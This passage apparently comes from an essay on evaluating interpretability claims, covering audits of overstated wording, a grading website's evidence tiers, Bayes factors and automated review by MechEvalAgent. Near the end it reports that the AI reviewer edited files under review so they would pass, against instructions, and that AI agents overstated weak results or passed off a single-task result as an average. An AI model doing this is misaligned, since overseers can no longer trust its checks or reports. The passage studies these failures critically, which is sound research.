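Lin and Liu then had two coders classify 30 papers, and report that none had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only the title, abstract and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so this result was almost guaranteed. When rating how far the authors disclosed their assumptions, the coders agreed on only 57 per cent of papers (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules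 may have been unclear instead.

A missing list of assumptions does not refute a claim. It makes the claim harder to test, because readers don't know which later findings would count against it. Lin and Liu therefore want authors to number their assumptions and, for each one, to test it, to show how the conclusions would change without it, or to say what finding would contradict it. For the name-completion circuit, they would list three:

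- the circuit contains every route to the answer
- patching does not activate a parallel route
- the difference in logits captures the behaviour

Readers can write such a list themselves and check it against later work. Variengien's scrubbing results, for example, count against the first assumption.

### Wording that outruns the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues placed each of 186 claims from 50 papers twice on Pearl's three levels, once for the evidence the method can provide and once for what the wording implies. A probe provides evidence of association, and an ablation provides evidence about an intervention. They counted words such as "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" as claims at the highest level.

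Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99, or 53.5 per cent (interval 44 to 63), were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, including 23 that were two levels too high. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. Twelve of the 99 were counted only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just mean the circuit that the authors found. If those 12 are not counted as overstated, the rate is 47.0 per cent.

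The range from 47 to 54 per cent, which Joshi and colleagues call robust, is too narrow. Language models did the scoring, with some human checks. When seven models classified the same claims under the same instructions, their rates ran from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, which had produced the main figure of 53.5 per cent in an interactive session, gave 41.9 per cent from a fixed prompt. Agreement among the models was 0.66 for the level of the method, above the threshold of 0.6 set in advance, but only 0.56 for the level of the wording.

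The word "encodes" shows why wording is hard to score. The paper's instructions to the models put it at the highest level, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A probing study's claim that a model encodes grammatical number is therefore two levels too high under the instructions but at the right level under the checklist.

Strong wording can also accompany strong evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm a network had learned. They rated this wording one or two levels too strong for the paper's methods, which were ablation and weight analysis. But several groups had replicated the findings, different methods gave consistent results, and the paper made specific predictions that could have failed.

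The wording score therefore helps identify sentences that need rewriting, but it is a poor guide to which results are wrong. It also doesn't account for hedging, since "may encode" received the same level as "encodes". A reader who finds a gap between the claim as written and the claim the method could test should give each its own verdict. The testable claim may well be supported while the written one is inconclusive.

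### Five tiers, with refutation to one side

The website Mechanistic Validity, whose overview page is dated May 2026, grades the evidence for published claims. It names no authors, and there is no sign of a paper or peer review behind it, so its grades are only as credible as the reasons it gives for them.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page describes five tiers:

| Tier | Main requirement | Example on that page |
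|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could be false, with at least one measurement | A sparse-autoencoder feature that is active mostly on nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more damage than removing random parts | The name-completion circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can do the task with little help, and removing it harms that task in particular | A GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year |
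| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every part is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition in a very small transformer |

A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it. The scheme also divides evidence into five types, such as the reliability of the measurements and the exclusion of rival explanations. The weakest type limits the claim's tier, so ten good ablations cannot make up for a metric that gives different results each time.

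Two verdicts are separate from the tiers. "Underdetermined" applies when the evidence fits several explanations about equally well. "Disconfirmed" applies when a claim's prediction failed, its evidence was an artefact of the method, or its central concept cannot be separated from something else. The site's example is a "bias circuit" that is indistinguishable from the circuit for knowledge about gender.

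The site sensibly keeps disconfirmation separate from its tiers of support. If disconfirmation were the lowest tier, a refuted claim would look as if it only needed more support, when someone must either revise the claim or find a flaw in the evidence against it. But the site does not say how far a result must be from the prediction to count as a failure, or how precise the result must be, so this verdict still needs the interval rule.

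The site also applies its scheme unevenly. The page about verdicts puts the circuit for later years in the third tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts it in the second. Unreliable measurement is supposed to keep a claim at "Proposed", yet the claim about knowledge editing is in the second tier despite a "weak" rating for measurement.

### The name-completion circuit and knowledge editing

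Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the name-completion circuit "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". It cites strong evidence from ablation, a coherent account of what the heads do, and weights that fit this account. The circuit misses the next tier mainly because nobody had tested whether removing it also harms other tasks, and because the score of 87 per cent has no published interval. Other researchers have also found different circuits that do the task about as well.

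The site shows what is missing with a table of three circuits and four tasks, in which only one of the twelve cells has a result. That result is wrong, because it gives 87 per cent as the drop in the logit gap when the circuit is removed, but 87 per cent is the share of the gap that the circuit keeps on its own. The grade is probably still justified, because the circuit passed Shi and colleagues' test of partial necessity.

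The site's pages also differ on whether the circuit is sufficient when the ablation uses values from other prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* lists this as an open question. The site's *Verdict* page on disconfirmation uses this sufficiency claim as its main example of a disconfirmed claim, but still treats the circuit as sufficient when the ablation uses averages. The second page is better because it specifies the ablation, so the two claims can have different verdicts.

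Claims about knowledge editing are harder to judge. Meng and colleagues (2022) claimed that language models store facts in particular MLP layers. They found the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact and edited the weights there with a method called ROME. An edit could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and edits like this changed the target answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

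According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this work, the success of the edits does not show that the layers store facts. The layers might instead process the subject of the sentence, in this case the tower. An edit there would also change the answer, and could disturb other facts about the tower, which fits the side effects that later studies found. The site puts the whole claim in the second tier, but separate verdicts are clearer:

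| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Editing these layers changes the model's answer to the target question | Supported |
| The edit changes nothing else | Refuted by the side effects |
| The layers store the fact | Inconclusive, because layers that process the subject would give the same results |

One of the site's examples of a side effect is doubtful. The site says that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place it in France, but a consistent edit would change that answer to Italy. It would be better evidence of a side effect if the model also placed the Louvre in Rome.

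### Grading one result in three ways

Some statisticians would replace verdicts with a continuous measure such as the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the claim that removing head N lowers accuracy by at least 5 points, it is

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the drop is at least 5 points / probability of the data if it is smaller

A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a value near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. To calculate the value, a researcher must specify how likely each size of drop is under each hypothesis. The table treats all drops from 5 to 25 points as equally likely if the claim is true, and all drops from −5 to 5 points as equally likely if it is false.

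| Data set | 95% interval | Three verdicts | Tier | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 16 to 24 | Supported | Causally suggestive, if random heads do less damage | Over 1 million |
| Negligible | −1 to 3 | Refuted | Disconfirmed | Below 1/10,000 |
| Wide | −5 to 17 | Inconclusive | Proposed | 0.7 |

The three verdicts do not show how strong the evidence is. An interval from 5.1 to 9 points would get the same "supported" verdict as one from 16 to 24, and a claim backed by one ablation gets the same verdict as one backed by several independent methods.

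The tiers record the variety of evidence, but they don't distinguish an untested claim from one whose test was too imprecise to be conclusive. Both are "Proposed", although the second has already been tested on 100 prompts and needs only more prompts.

The Bayes factor shows how strong the evidence is, but it depends on the assumed effect sizes. If the largest plausible drop were 15 points instead of 25, the value for the wide data set would rise from 0.7 to 1.3, and the data would slightly favour the claim instead of counting against it. Like an interval, the Bayes factor does not show whether the test is broken.

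Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects single scores because two claims with the same score can have very different weaknesses. For example, a circuit with excellent ablation results in one model is not equivalent to one with moderate results in two model families. This is a good argument against averaging different types of evidence into one number, but it gives little reason to omit an interval or a Bayes factor for a single test, which involves only one type of evidence.

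The most useful summary of a published claim is probably a verdict with its interval, followed by the details the site requires: the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap, and the scope.

### Who could apply the standards

Peer reviewers rarely have time to rerun experiments, and they judge a paper only once. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous review on a shared platform. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when an experiment proved faulty, readers could find every claim that relied on it.

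Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third later found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. A shared platform for criticism might have revealed this sooner, since much criticism of this kind is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. However, the proposal hasn't been tried, and it depends on researchers doing unpaid work for which journals give little credit.

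*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review with MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a study, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. The system reviewed 30 pieces of interpretability research: 10 replications and 10 open-ended projects by AI agents, and 10 code repositories by human researchers. MechEvalAgent and human experts used the same checklist of 23 yes-or-no items on whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold in new settings.

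The system agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of items in each of these three areas. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 further issues. When it could not see or run the code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average. Some of the faults it found directly affect verdicts. One AI agent tried to replicate the name-completion circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. In another project, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts.

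These figures need some caution. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them judged each study. Some of the 51 further issues may also be false alarms, because the system ran three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. The experts passed roughly 600 items, so if each run wrongly failed 3 per cent of those, and the errors were independent, there would be about 50 false alarms. Nobody outside the team has checked all 51 issues, although the experts rated the system's reports above 4.7 out of 5, and several of the published examples are plainly real, such as missing code for experiments that a paper reports.

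In early runs, the system also sometimes edited the files under review so that they would pass, despite instructions not to, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It is best suited to checking whether the code does what the paper describes, as with the misplaced ablation that Huang found. The experts caught 20 failures that it missed, including one in which an AI agent had presented a result from a single task as an average over several.

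Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests, would need the same scrutiny. The audits by Lin and Liu and by Joshi and colleagues covered research papers, so they don't show whether any system card from 2026 states what would count against its interpretability findings. Such statements would matter most for reassuring results. If a card reported that features linked to deception stayed inactive during a test, a reader would need to know what level of activity would have counted as a warning, and whether the same features become active in a model known to deceive.

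### Objections to labels and guidelines

One objection is that labels hide uncertainty. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this about their own checklist, which requires yes-or-no answers even when the evidence is mixed. Allowing an "inconclusive" verdict partly addresses this, and publishing the interval lets readers see how close a result was to the margin. Neither helps if people repeat only the label, which is likely once a claim reaches a news report or policy document. A label that includes the scope, such as "supported for mean ablation in GPT-2 small", is harder to misuse.

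Another objection is that no set of guidelines can fit every method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a framework with five dimensions, including faithfulness and human interpretability, but concedes that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that a method can do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision, and never serve as a definitive test of quality. Lin and Liu avoid much of the problem by asking authors to state their method's assumptions and by offering a separate template for each common method.

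These replies justify reporting rules better than they justify pass marks. Any ablation study can report its replacement value, control and interval, but a universal threshold is much harder to defend. For example, Mechanistic Validity suggests a selectivity index above 10 as one way to qualify for its third tier, but the right figure surely depends on how closely the comparison tasks resemble the one under test.

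Lin and Liu consider the worry that authors would fill a compulsory assumptions section with standard phrases. They want reviewers to tell real assumptions from empty ones, which takes expertise that many reviewers lack. A simpler check is whether the section includes a result that would change the conclusion. For example, instead of "We assume that patching is valid", a paper could say "If a direction at right angles to this one has the same effect, we withdraw the claim", which another researcher could test.
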